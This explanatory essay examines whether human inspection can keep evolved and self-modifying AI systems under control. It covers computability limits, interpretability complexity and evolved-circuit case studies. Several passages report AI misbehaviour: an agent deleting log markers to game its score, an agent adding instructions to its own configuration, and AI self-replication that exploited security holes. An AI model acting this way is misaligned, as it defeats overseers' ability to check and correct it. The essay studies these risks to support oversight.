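# Containing AI by human inspection, and what happens when people can no longer understand what they inspect

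## The argument against relying on human inspection

In AI safety, containment means the measures that stop an AI system, or anything it produces, from having effects its operators have not allowed. The most familiar measure is human inspection, in which a person examines what the system has made, or what it is about to become, and uses their own understanding to decide whether to let it through. An "artifact" is anything that person might examine, such as a program, a circuit, a mathematical proof or the numerical weights of a neural network.

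People already inspect AI output in everyday work. Programmers read model-written code before running it. Engineers review changes that a system proposes to make to itself, such as a new line in its standing instructions or a rewritten tool, and accept or reject them. Editors read a model's draft before publishing it.

A good deal of policy relies on human inspection. AI scientists meeting at the International Dialogues on AI Safety agreed in 2024 that no AI system should copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their capabilities and limits. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that the Act does not clearly specify how much understanding is enough.

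The argument against relying on inspection applies especially to evolved systems, which are shaped by repeated variation and selection, without a designer choosing each part. The coding agent in *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) is a recent example. It produces modified copies of its own Python code, and a test harness scores each copy on programming tasks. The copies that still work go into an archive, from which later copies are made. Some evolved systems are also open-ended, meaning they keep producing artifacts that an observer finds new and can still learn from.

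### The argument step by step

Several papers have each made part of the argument. Assembled, it runs like this:

1. Inspection contains only what the inspector can judge. A dangerous artifact that looks harmless to the person examining it goes through.
2. Judging an artifact requires understanding it, at least well enough to foresee what it will do where it could cause harm.
3. Evolved systems come out of selection for performance. Nothing in that process favours artifacts that people can understand, unless somebody adds the requirement.
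4. As the system improves, its artifacts therefore tend to outgrow people's understanding of them, and the inspector's verdict carries less and less information.
5. The approval step still takes place. Somebody still signs, and the record looks the same whether or not that person understood what they signed.

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) state the link between judging and understanding most clearly, in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. They write that people who guide an open-ended system must at least partly understand what its new artifacts mean, and that growing complexity makes this harder until informed oversight is no longer possible. An open-ended system is by definition one whose artifacts the observer can learn from, so a system that people can no longer understand is no longer open-ended for them. Hughes and colleagues therefore count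 understandability as part of what makes such a system useful at all, as well as a safety feature. This gives developers a reason besides safety to keep their systems understandable, though perhaps a weak one, because a customer can profit from a faster program without knowing why it is faster.

The claim about selection goes back to Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman's *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020). In ordinary machine learning, the designer specifies the desired result as an objective and optimises for it. In open-ended search, the designer sets up incentives and an environment and hopes that something good will emerge, which is closer to regulating an economy than to designing a product. Their main example is biological evolution. Its only incentive was to survive and reproduce, and it produced the human brain, which neuroscientists still have not reverse-engineered. They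 argue that if a search process produced new learning architectures of even moderate complexity, people could need an inordinate amount of effort to understand how they work. They call this a tension between creativity and control, because the freedom that lets a search find things nobody thought of also gives the designer less control over what it finds.

Selection also favors whatever raises the score, even if it defeats the designer's purpose. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) describes how researchers working on the Darwin Gödel Machine wanted agents that did not hallucinate tool use, that is, report running tools they had never run. The evaluation used special markers in the logs to detect this, and one descendant agent reached a perfect score by removing the markers. A stronger search would have found such a trick sooner. A person reading the change might well have caught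 it, which is the case for inspection, but could miss the same trick in a change that nobody can follow.

Selection can fail to favour understandable artifacts without favouring obscure ones. The conclusion that people will understand less therefore needs a further, empirical premise, that many of the best-performing designs happen to be hard to follow. *Darwin Godel Machine* raises this only as a possibility, saying that repeated self-modification "could" lead to increasingly complex and uninterpretable internal logic. A successor system, described in *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), gives some evidence against the premise. Its agents can rewrite even the procedure by which they improve themselves, yet the evolved code printed in the paper is ordinary Python with explanatory comments, and the agents' stored notes are in plain English. A language model wrote those changes,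 and language models learn from code that people wrote for other people to read. The premise is probably more likely to hold for systems whose variations arise blindly. Even so, Zhang and colleagues warn that self-modifying systems may come to evolve "far more rapidly than humans can audit or interpret".

Bodkin and colleagues write that "approval of AI-written output without comprehension is meaningless". That goes a little too far. An approver who understands nothing can still delay a release, and others can hold them accountable for approving it. Bodkin and colleagues themselves cite an experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more carefully. But an approver who doesn't understand an artifact cannot tell whether it is safe or dangerous, and anyone who reads the record later may assume that they could.

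### Too much to read, or too hard to follow

Inspection can fail in two ways. One is the volume limit, where people could understand each piece but don't have time to read it all. Suppose a search loop emits 1,000 lines of code every ten minutes, or 6,000 an hour. If a careful reader gets through 400 lines an hour, keeping up takes 15 people at a time, or 45 people on eight-hour shifts if the loop runs round the clock. That many readers would be expensive, but hiring them or slowing the loop down would solve the problem.

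Now suppose the loop produces only one program a day, 400 lines long, and it beats every earlier program at its task. All 15 readers read every line within an hour, but none can work out how the program does it. Adding a sixteenth reader or giving them all a free week does not help. This is the depth limit, where inspection fails because people cannot understand the artifact well enough, however much time they spend on it.

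Sampling only partly overcomes the limit of volume. A reader who picks 400 of the hour's 6,000 lines at random has a 1 in 15 chance of including a single bad line, but about a 97 in 100 chance of catching at least one instance of a fault that recurs in 50 places. Spot checks therefore work well for recurring faults and badly for a rare, serious one. They do nothing about the limit of depth, because the reader cannot recognise the fault even when looking straight at it.

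Some cases fall between the two. The mathematician Norbert Wiener identified one in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He granted that people may in principle comprehend any machine they build "sooner or later", but saw no guarantee that they could do so in much less time than the machine takes to operate. If one expert needs a month to master a program, pausing the system would help, as it would with a problem of volume. But hiring more experts would not, because 15 of them cannot master the program in two days when somebody has to hold the whole of it in mind at once.

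In *Position*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) call for putting safety research ahead of the deployment of open-ended agents. They describe human oversight as limited both by scale and by the difficulty of evaluating complex artifacts. One of their cases is an example of the first limit, although it looks like the second. An agent called OpenClaw reportedly scheduled a nightly job that added new behavioural instructions to its own configuration file, and people noticed the resulting drift in its behaviour only two weeks later. Any user who opened the file could presumably have read the new instructions, but apparently no one opened it.

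Bodkin and colleagues expect AI to produce more output than people can review long before that output becomes too difficult for experts to understand. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes the same problem for ordinary users, whose agents generate intermediate steps and outputs faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. The problem is unlikely to ease while developers hand a growing share of AI development to AI systems, as Anthropic reports doing in *When AI builds itself*.

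People already can't fully understand some of the artifacts they would have to inspect. Bodkin and colleagues propose audits in which researchers must explain their own work to an examiner without help from AI. The examiner expects them to thoroughly understand the design and how the implementation behaves. For a model's internals and the root causes of its behavior, the examiner expects only the level of understanding that prevails in the industry, because nobody understands these thoroughly.

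### Replies to the argument

One reply is that inspectors never needed full understanding. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, take roughly this view in "A narrowing window to understand AI", an editorial in *Science* in June 2026. They accept most of the argument, including that AI systems now design and refine other AI systems through "recursive cycles that can outpace human understanding", and that the mechanisms behind the results get harder to explain even though the results stay visible. But according to TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI*, they want people to keep enough insight for meaningful oversight, without having to follow every line of code or every parameter. They hold that even with partial understanding, people can catch risks before they become too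 embedded to undo. They also want systems that contribute to their own development to produce explanations that people can examine.

This seems right in some cases. A reviewer can sometimes see that a program never opens a network connection without knowing how it sorts its data. How much partial understanding helps depends on whether a reviewer can identify the dangerous property separately, which an editorial cannot settle. Horvitz and West also raise a danger that neither limit covers: people may "gradually lose interest in understanding and guiding AI", including the parts they could still follow.

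Another reply is that people can control something without understanding it at all. The best example, from Ecoffet and colleagues, is animal breeding. People bred wolves into dogs, and breeders in a well-known experiment tamed foxes in 30 generations, by choosing among animals and with no theory of the canine brain. But a breeder sees only how a fox behaves in the pen, which may not predict how it will behave outside. Toads that people released in Australia to control a pest left the pest untouched and did great damage elsewhere. Ecoffet and colleagues find the evidence too mixed for a verdict and offer few confident recommendations.

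The most practical reply is to change what selection rewards. *Darwin Godel Machine* suggests adding transparency to the criteria agents compete on. Hughes and colleagues prefer designs whose goal includes teaching their human observers. Sheth and colleagues propose complexity budgets, which cap how much an artifact may change between versions so that reviewers can keep up.

All of these target the argument's weakest point, the claim that nothing favours understandable artifacts, and where they work the conclusion does not follow. However, for a single reader to keep up with the imaginary loop, its operators would have to run it at a fifteenth of its speed. Sheth and colleagues hold that speed, novelty and safety always trade off against one another in open-ended systems. They assert this more than they demonstrate it, but it is plainly true of a budget that works by slowing things down.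 Selection can also produce agents that game a score for understandability, as the agent that deleted the log markers gamed its own score.

If human inspection is not enough, other safeguards must supplement it. Sandboxing runs an artifact in an isolated computing environment that restricts what it can reach, which limits the damage it can do even if nobody understands it. Formal verification provides a machine-checked mathematical proof that a system meets its specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. Automated interpretability uses AI systems to explain the internal workings of other AI systems. Ecoffet and colleagues called for it in 2020 because they doubted that manual analysis could keep pace. Each of these methods reduces how much an inspector must understand, but none clearly eliminates the need for human understanding. An assessment of any of them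 should therefore identify what a person must still understand for the protection to hold.

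## What theory says about judging a program in advance

The argument against human inspection is about how much people can follow, but an older result in computer science limits any inspector, human or machine. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no general method can tell, for every program, whether it behaves that way. As the proof shows, Rice's theorem doesn't mean that nobody can check an advanced AI system before running it, though people sometimes read it that way.

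### Why no checker is right about every program

Take the property "never performs action X", where X might be sending a file over the network. Suppose somebody had a perfect checker for this property, one that accepts any program, always finishes and always answers correctly. They could then use it to solve the halting problem, which is to tell whether a given program, started on a given input, will ever stop:

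1. Pick any program T and any input I.
2. Write a new program that first runs T on I inside a simulation, where nothing T does has an outside effect, and then performs X.
3. If T stops, the new program goes on to perform X. If T runs forever, the new program never gets that far.
4. Give the new program to the checker. The answer "never performs X" means that T runs forever, and the opposite answer means that T stops.

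Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method solves the halting problem for every program and input. If one did, a programmer could use it to write a contrary program. This program would read the text of any program, determine whether that program would stop when given its own text, and then do the opposite. Given its own text, the contrary program would stop if and only if it ran forever, which is a contradiction. Therefore neither the method nor the perfect checker exists.

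Rice's theorem covers what programs do, not how they are written. A checker can easily confirm that a program is under 100 lines long or contains no network command.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) give the best-known application to AI in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They imagine a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best human minds, in perfect isolation, and experts who must decide whether to let it out. A function Harm(R, D) determines whether the program R will harm people when its input is D, the state of the world, and a function Control(R, D) blocks R if so and runs it if not. The proof uses a program called HaltHarm, which runs a program T on an input I and then runs a routine that harms people. HaltHarm reaches that routine only if T halts, so anyone who could compute Harm for HaltHarm could solve the halting problem. Harm therefore can't be computed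 in general.

To connect this with superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that R can simulate any computer program, that D can include any input to such a program, and that R has at least one operation that harms people. Even a web browser meets the simulation assumption, since it will run whatever program a web page supplies. Alfonseca and colleagues note that people run billions of programs without formal guarantees and use smartphones every day without catastrophic harm. They doubt that this practical safety would carry over to a superintelligence, but they accept that computability theory cannot settle whether it would. Their title is stronger than their corollary, which is that no single algorithm can solve every instance of the containment problem.

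Alfonseca and colleagues also use the "busy beaver" puzzle to show how quickly prediction gets hard. A busy beaver is the machine that, among all halting machines with the same number of internal states, writes the most symbols on a blank tape. The five-state champion writes 4,098 symbols and takes 47,176,870 steps. When the paper was written, about 40 five-state machines remained that nobody could prove would run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled all of them with a computer-checked proof. People solved the five-state case by working through the difficult machines, but the general problem remains unsolvable because no fixed set of methods works for machines of every size. That should worry anyone who plans to use a checker designed today on an evolved system's ever-growing programs.

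### A checker that may refuse

A perfect checker must always finish, never pass a dangerous program, and never refuse a safe one. Rice's theorem rules out a checker that meets all three requirements, but not one that sometimes refuses safe programs. A crude checker of this kind passes only programs that contain no command that can perform X. A better one spends a fixed time looking for a proof that X never happens and refuses the program if it finds none, which is roughly how working proof systems treat real software.

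A cautious checker rejects some safe programs. Consider a program that searches the whole numbers for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem and performs X if it finds one. In 1990 a cautious checker would have had to reject it, because nobody could rule out a counterexample. Andrew Wiles has since proved the theorem, so a checker equipped with his proof could pass the same program unchanged. Better proofs can therefore let a checker pass more safe programs. But no cautious checker can pass them all, because it would then be a perfect checker, which cannot exist.

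Alfonseca and colleagues warn that even in the best case, some small error rate will remain in deciding whether a machine is harmful. But the mathematics allows a checker that never lets a harmful program through and errs only by refusing safe ones. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that verification works only for very restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty cannot work within such restrictions. They may be right, but this is a judgement about usefulness, not part of the proof. The theorem does not establish how many useful programs a cautious checker would refuse, which could be one in a hundred or nearly all of them.

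The figure could easily be high for evolved systems. A human programmer who knows that the checker must find a proof can write code that makes the proof easy, but blind variation does not aim for this. If refused programs drop out of the population, though, selection will start to favour programs that the checker can verify, including any that exploit a gap between what the checker proves and what its designers wanted.

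People face the same limit as machines. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a person with paper, pencil and rubber, working under strict discipline, is in effect a universal computer. Yampolskiy (2024), in *On monitorability of AI*, cites a similar result by the computer scientists van Leeuwen and Wiedermann, that an observer cannot always tell, by inspecting and monitoring a robot's program, whether the robot will always obey given rules. But an inspector can avoid this limit, as a cautious checker does, by rejecting any program they can't judge. The case against human inspection is about inspectors who approve things they don't understand, so Rice's theorem gives it little direct support.

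Real computers also have finite memory, unlike Turing's machines. A program with finite memory and no outside input must eventually either stop or return to a state it has been in before, so in principle a checker can run it until one of these happens and learn whether it ever stops. This is infeasible in practice because even 300 bits of memory have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, makes the same point with chess, a finite game that nobody can search to the end. He adds that a certificate for one finite machine does not extend to every finite machine the system might later become, and that no algorithm can settle the question for all of them.

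### How long a safety check stays valid

The discussion so far has assumed a program that doesn't change. An open-ended system produces one artifact after another, and an inspector who has judged the early ones wants to know what can be inferred about the later ones. The formal definition of open-endedness by Hughes and colleagues helps make this question precise.

An observer watches the artifacts arrive. After seeing the first t of them, the observer predicts a later one, number T. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how far off the prediction is, and E stands for its expected value. The system shows novelty if, for an observer who stops learning at t, there is always something harder to predict further on:

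for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

It is learnable if seeing more of the history always makes a given future artifact easier to predict:

whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

A system is open-ended for that observer if both conditions hold. A television showing random static fails because it shows nothing new once the observer has learned the statistics of the static. It also fails if somebody keeps switching it to an arbitrary new kind of static, because the earlier kinds don't help the observer predict the next.

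Whether a program is open-ended depends on who is watching and for how long. A program that designs aircraft may be open-ended for an engineering student but not for a mouse, which cannot learn from the designs. AdA, an agent that learns tasks in a simulated 3D world, produces little that is new after about a month of training.

Sheth and colleagues add harm to the picture. Write R(t, T) for the harm that the observer, having seen t artifacts, expects from artifact T. The artifact counts as acceptably safe if R(t, T) is no greater than some threshold ε. What they call a failure of temporal safety certification occurs when an artifact meets the threshold and a later one doesn't:

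for some t < T < T′, R(t, T) ≤ ε but R(t, T′) > ε

A made-up example shows how a certificate expires. Let the loss be the number of artifacts that have appeared since the inspector last studied one, so ℓ(t, T) = T − t. This satisfies both conditions, since the loss grows as T increases and shrinks as t increases. Suppose the harm is the probability of a serious fault, at 0.2% for each unit of loss, and the threshold is 1%. An inspector who has studied the first ten artifacts can then pass numbers 11 to 15, whose risks run from 0.2% to 1%, but not number 16, whose risk is 1.2%. If the inspector then studies numbers 11 to 15, the risk for number 16 drops to 0.2%.

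Now suppose the system produces an artifact every hour, but the inspector needs two hours to study each one. When number 12 appears, the inspector has studied only six, and the risk is 1.2%. This is the volume limit, and running the system at half speed would solve it. The depth limit arises if the inspector cannot learn anything from artifacts after number 20. Number 26 then has a loss of 6 however long the inspector studies, and every later artifact has a larger loss. The learnability condition fails in this case, even though the system may still be producing better programs.

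The 0.2% is an assumption, and much depends on it. The definition of open-endedness does not connect surprise with harm. A system that composed ever stranger piano music could stay open-ended forever without hurting anyone. Sheth and colleagues similarly say that novelty and learnability alone do not imply that a system can drift out of alignment (how well its behaviour fits human values). Those two properties do imply that an inspector's knowledge goes out of date. How much this matters depends on what the artifacts can do. Both risks in the formula are also estimated at the same moment, so a careful inspector might foresee the problem and put an expiry date on the certificate.

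### Systems that rewrite themselves

In June 2026 Gumbau Mezquita made a stronger claim, that a safety certificate can last only once a system has reached "semantic stasis", in which its code may still change but what the code computes does not. He treats self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its next version, and asks for which programs the rule leaves the safety verdict unchanged. Whether the verdict stays the same is itself a property of a program's behaviour, so by Rice's theorem no procedure can decide it for every program. He concludes that no algorithm can take a program known to be safe and decide whether its next version will be safe too, and he argues that only narrow AI can be certified to remain safe.

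The proof assumes that the next version depends only on what the current program computes, not on how it is written. Real self-modifying agents edit their own code, so two agents that behave identically today can have different successors. The proof also counts a program that does nothing as unsafe, which is odd for a property like "never performs X". This assumption matters less, because Rice's theorem needs only one program whose safety verdict stays the same after modification and another whose verdict changes.

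The step from the theorem to the conclusion is a bigger problem. The theorem covers all programs, including those that nobody knows to be safe or unsafe now, while the conclusion covers only programs already known to be safe. The paper's own example shows that the theorem can be true while the conclusion is false. In the example, a program is safe if it gives an answer for every input, and the rule produces a next version that answers only when the input is 0, so every safe program becomes unsafe. An algorithm that always says no can therefore decide whether a safe program's next version will be safe, although the conclusion implies that no algorithm can.

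A weaker claim still holds. Under some rules for producing a program's next version, knowing that the current version is safe provides no general way to tell whether the next one will be. Suppose a program contains a routine it never uses, and the rule makes the next version simulate that routine and then perform X. The current version is safe, but the next version is safe only if the routine runs forever, and no procedure can determine that for every routine.

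A system can, however, keep changing without losing its certificate. For example, a program could print 1, then rewrite itself into a program that prints 2, then 3, and so on, computing something new at every step without ever sending a file. A more useful system might rewrite everything except a fixed filter on its own output. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that his theorem need not apply if operators permit only a small set of changes, though this would limit self-improvement. But he calls a system "general" only if it modifies itself without restriction, so the claim that only narrow AI can keep a certificate is partly a matter of definition.

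Operators can also check each new version from scratch. Unless the system waits for the verdict, the new version will act unchecked until the check is finished. If a system rewrites itself every ten minutes without waiting, and each check takes an hour, every version will be replaced before its check is finished. Waiting closes this gap, but it doesn't make the check complete. Gumbau Mezquita also proves that some flaws escape any examination that covers only a limited part of a system's behaviour.

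### How hard it is to explain a neural network

A trained neural network has a fixed number of neurons, so a computer could in principle answer many questions about its workings by trying every combination of neurons. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied how the time needed to answer such questions grows with the size of the network. They analysed multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of network that is also a component of the models behind today's chatbots. An explanation, in their study, is a small group of neurons that accounts for a behaviour. Researchers call such a group a circuit, but "subnetwork" avoids confusion with electronic circuits.

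| Question about the network | Difficulty in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Which neurons respond to one set of inputs and not to another? | Fast |
| Is there a subnetwork that reproduces the output for one input and includes at least one neuron it cannot do without? | Fast |
| Is there a subnetwork of at most a given size that reproduces the output for one input? | NP-complete |
| Is there one that does so for every possible input? | Harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
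| Does the output for one input survive the loss of any few neurons from a given set? | coNP-complete, but manageable if the set is small |

"NP-complete" means that a fast method for answering this question would also give fast methods for a huge family of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Using a shallower network doesn't remove the difficulty, and neither does accepting an approximate answer, at least under the five kinds of approximation that Adolfi and colleagues examined.

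The hard question takes far more computation than the easy one. A network of 100 neurons has about 10³⁰ possible subnetworks, and a computer testing a billion per second would need some 40 trillion years to test them all. The easy question takes about seven tests. The search starts with an empty group of neurons, which fails to reproduce the output, and the whole network, which succeeds. It tests a group halfway between them and keeps the half of the range that still has a failure at one end and a success at the other. This repeats until the two ends differ by a single neuron, and removing that neuron from the larger group breaks the behaviour.

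The quick answer may be of little use to an inspector. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes a toy network of six parts whose output always equals its second input. A subnetwork of five parts passes the easy test, but one of those parts gives the right output on its own, and the other four cancel each other out. An inspector given the five-part explanation would spend most of their time studying parts that make no difference.

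These are worst-case results, and they don't show that any particular trained network is hard to explain. Programs called SAT solvers routinely solve large instances of NP-complete problems, and Adolfi and colleagues point out that some of their questions about a single input can be translated into a form these programs accept. Training might also leave networks with a structure that makes them easier to explain. Adolfi and colleagues accept that this is possible but think the evidence so far is against it, because existing methods often disagree with one another and find subnetworks that stop matching the full network on new inputs.

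The newer work by Hadad and colleagues is somewhat more encouraging. Their algorithms found subnetworks within several image-recognition networks and proved that each subnetwork's output stays close to the full network's throughout a region of inputs. Subnetworks found the usual way, by testing on samples, could stop matching the full network after a tiny change to the input. But the networks were standard ones from verification research, which are small compared with a language model, and the proofs cover only regions around chosen inputs. A proven subnetwork is also only a list of parts, and a person or an automated tool still has to work out what those parts do.

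### Breeding AI and letting it run wild

Whether evolved systems will produce programs that are hard to judge depends on what selection favours, which is more a question for biologists. Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry addressed this question in *PNAS* in April 2026. They warn of "evolvable AI", which they define as AI whose "components, learning rules, and deployment conditions" can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution (quoted in the blog The NESS, 2026).

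They distinguish a breeder setting, where people decide which systems get copied, as with dogs and wheat, from an ecosystem setting, where systems copy themselves and those that copy best become common. In the ecosystem setting, a variant that happens to evade deletion will leave more copies than one that doesn't, whether or not anybody wanted that. Human inspection plays no part in this setting, because copying no longer requires human approval.

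The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied in *PNAS* in July that AI is domesticated, not feral. An essay on Human Progress explains that an animal is domesticated if people control its reproduction, which makes the house cat only partly domesticated. In an earlier paper, *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Simon Friederich agreed that superintelligent AIs reproducing without human supervision could be a grave threat, but Boudry argues that Müller and his co-authors overstate how close this is.

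Boudry has a good case on who controls copying, at least for systems like the coding agent described earlier, whose copies go into an archive that researchers set up. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that AI systems have already copied themselves in experiments, in some cases by exploiting security holes in the host computer. They accept that this isn't yet evolution, but say it could lead to the ecosystem setting. They also invoke the precautionary principle, arguing that the stakes are high enough that regulators should prepare for the worst outcome experts consider possible. That is a reason to act early, but it doesn't give regulators a way to determine when a system has crossed from one setting to the other. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want measurable thresholds for this.

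Müller and colleagues have a stronger reply, which applies even if people keep full control of copying. Dog breeders selected for tameness, but AI developers will probably select mainly for ability. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where some of the team work, warns that this may erode control. Like the fox breeders, developers will also have to judge complex systems by their "phenotype", or outward behaviour, and tests seldom reveal rare disasters. A system that fails catastrophically once in a million uses has a 99% chance of passing 10,000 tests. To find that fault, developers have to read the program as well as watch it run.

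## Case studies of evolved circuits and programs

Since the 1990s, a few researchers have taken evolved designs apart and recorded how much they could explain. Their cases show that selection can produce designs that experts struggle to understand, but not how often this happens, because people tend to write up strange results and some of the best-known experiments were designed to produce them.

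### A circuit that used more than its wiring

In the most famous case, Adrian Thompson, an engineer at the University of Sussex, evolved a circuit on a real chip instead of in a simulation (*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, 1996). The chip was a field-programmable gate array, which software can reconfigure at any time. It had 64 by 64 cells, each of which could act as a simple logic gate and exchange signals with its four neighbours. Thompson used only a 10 by 10 corner, which could be fully described in 1,800 bits.

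The circuit had to tell two tones apart, one of 1 kHz (1,000 cycles per second) and one of 10 kHz, by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This is trivially easy with a clock. Thompson supplied no clock and no components from outside the chip, and each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, roughly 100,000 times faster than the tones repeat. Many people thought it couldn't work. The search went like this:

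1. Start with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits.
2. Load each string onto the chip and play it ten half-second bursts of sound, five of each tone in random order. Score it by how much its average output voltage differs between the tones.
3. Copy the best string unchanged into the next generation. Make the other 49 from parents, choosing high scorers more often, usually splicing two parents together and changing 2.7 bits per string on average.
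4. Go back to step 2.

The best circuit in the first generation put out 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 220, the best one more or less copied its input to its output. By generation 3,500, the behaviour looked right on an oscilloscope, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson stopped the search at generation 5,000, after it had run for two to three weeks while he worked on something else. The search had tested at most 250,000 of some 10⁵⁴² possible configurations.

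Thompson then looked for the cells the circuit needed. Only about half of the corner had any path of wires and gates leading to the output. A program repeatedly picked a cell at random, held its output at a constant value, and left it that way if the circuit still worked as well as before. This left 32 cells that he could not hold constant without making the circuit perform worse. Some of these had no path to the output, yet holding one of them constant made the circuit perform much worse. Thompson suspected that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

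An inspector working from the wiring diagram would have crossed those cells out. The diagram was correct, and an engineer could have understood every gate in it, but the circuit's behaviour also depended on physical effects that wiring diagrams do not show.

Thompson has a good explanation for this. Engineers can't solve the equations for every piece of metal and silicon at once, so they break a system into parts, restrict how the parts can affect one another, and repeat this at a higher level. Their designs are understandable because engineers have to understand a design to produce it. The search only had to measure how well each circuit performed, so it didn't need these restrictions. This supports the claim that selection for performance does nothing to favour understandable artifacts, though Thompson deliberately left out the usual restrictions to see what would happen.

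The circuit also depended on temperature and on the piece of silicon it ran on. It worked perfectly within about five degrees of 31°C, the range the chip had stayed in during the search. The output began to flicker on one tone or the other when a 60-watt bulb beside the chip warmed it to 43°C, and when open laboratory windows on a cool evening brought it down to 23.5°C. The circuit's score fell by about 7% on a different region of the same chip. Another member of the final population did almost perfectly there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The circuit also did worse on a second chip of the same model.

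### How much a partial explanation can settle

By 1999 Thompson and another engineer, Paul Layzell, had explained most of the circuit. They treated the cells as ordinary logic gates and redrew the circuit as three linked parts. When the input goes high, the feedback loops in two of these parts stop changing within 20 nanoseconds and stay fixed until the input drops. Within 200 nanoseconds of the drop, the output settles at the correct level, which depends on how long the input was high.

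The input pulse lasts 500 microseconds for the low tone and 50 for the high one, and the two engineers could find no activity in the circuit during either. They measured its power consumption, brought internal signals out to the chip's pins, and built a detector for very short pulses. Neither a simulation nor a copy of the circuit built from separate chips reproduced the behaviour. Their best guess was that electric charge slowly built up or drained away somewhere in the chip, but they could not confirm it. They did explain the unconnected cells, which lie along the signal paths between the parts and slightly alter the delays there.

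Some circuits run normally for a long time and then suddenly change their behaviour because of their own internal dynamics, and the short tests in an evolutionary search would never reveal this. The two engineers also showed that such a change is very unlikely in this circuit, because every high stretch of the input resets the logic to a fixed state. They could establish this without knowing how the circuit measures time.

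This case is probably the best evidence for the view that inspectors can manage with partial understanding. The inspectors had some luck, since nobody had selected for the reset and another circuit might not have had one. Getting this far with 32 cells also took two specialists and a good deal of ingenuity.

For critical uses, Thompson and Layzell suggested putting a complex circuit inside a simpler error-recovery system, which would detect a failure and reset the circuit to a safe state. Engineers might be able to formally verify the simpler system. People would then need to understand that system more than the circuit, but they would still have to know how to recognize a failure. A simple error-recovery system could detect an output that flickers between 0 and 5 volts, but it would need its own tone detector to catch a steady wrong answer.

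### Circuits that used the room around them

Layzell had also evolved his own circuits, using ten transistors on a board of programmable switches. He wanted a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit whose output repeats 25,000 times a second. Transistors connected at random hardly ever oscillate, so he rewarded any strong output, even noise, to give the search somewhere to start. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) reports that 10 of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency.

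Some circuits scored well without oscillating. On an oscilloscope, their output was weak and its frequency was unstable. They had apparently worked as radios, amplifying signals from nearby computers. Metal tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial. The signals stayed steady for the 2 milliseconds that each measurement lasted, which was long enough to earn a good score.

In earlier experiments, some of Layzell's circuits depended on other equipment in the room. Some used the oscilloscope as a path to ground and stopped working when somebody unplugged it. Some oscillators ran until somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. An inspector could not have discovered these dependencies by studying the circuits alone. Bird and Layzell note that constraining the search would make its circuits more transparent but would sacrifice whatever advantages unconventional designs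 have.

How far this applies to software is unclear. Digital computers are designed to keep stray voltages from affecting results, and a program normally runs the same way on two machines of the same type. But a program can still depend on the particular set of test problems used to evolve it.

### A 45-line rule and its descendants

Computer scientists now use language models to evolve the programs that run large computer systems. The model proposes a change to a program, an evaluator scores the result on a fixed set of test problems, and the best versions continue to the next round. *AICHILLES* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines the programs this process produces, beginning with a program called Prism.

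Prism decides which of many language models should run on which graphics processor (GPU) in a shared cluster. It defines a GPU's "pressure" as the total requests to its models divided by the memory it has left to serve them, so 12 units of requests and 4 units of free memory give a pressure of 3. A good placement keeps the highest pressure on any GPU low. The human-written rule, which takes 45 lines, sorts the models by how demanding they are and puts each one on the GPU with the lowest pressure at that moment.

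Two evolution frameworks, both using Claude Opus 4.6, improved on this rule's benchmark score. OpenEvolve produced a 66-line program that also accounts for each model's size and estimates the pressure after each possible placement. Engram's 456-line program scored higher. It tries many orderings and placement rules, and after each attempt searches for models to move or swap.

Both programs are slower than the original human rule. To place 100 models on 50 GPUs, the human rule makes about 5,000 comparisons (100 × 50), while OpenEvolve's program makes about 250,000 (100 × 50 × 50) because it scans all the other GPUs for each one it considers. Doubling the number of GPUs doubles the human rule's work and quadruples that of OpenEvolve's program. Engram's program also slows down sharply as the cluster grows. Speed matters because operators have to recompute the placement whenever demand shifts,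 and the cluster runs on the old placement until the new one is ready.

The evolved programs could also give worse answers. OpenEvolve's program multiplies a model's demand by its size, so small models with heavy demand have to wait. This suited the benchmark but can work poorly when there are many such models. Zhou and colleagues warn that Engram's program can get stuck with a placement that no single swap improves, because it accepts a swap only if it helps immediately. However, their later automated search found crashes and slow running in Engram's programs, but no loss of quality.

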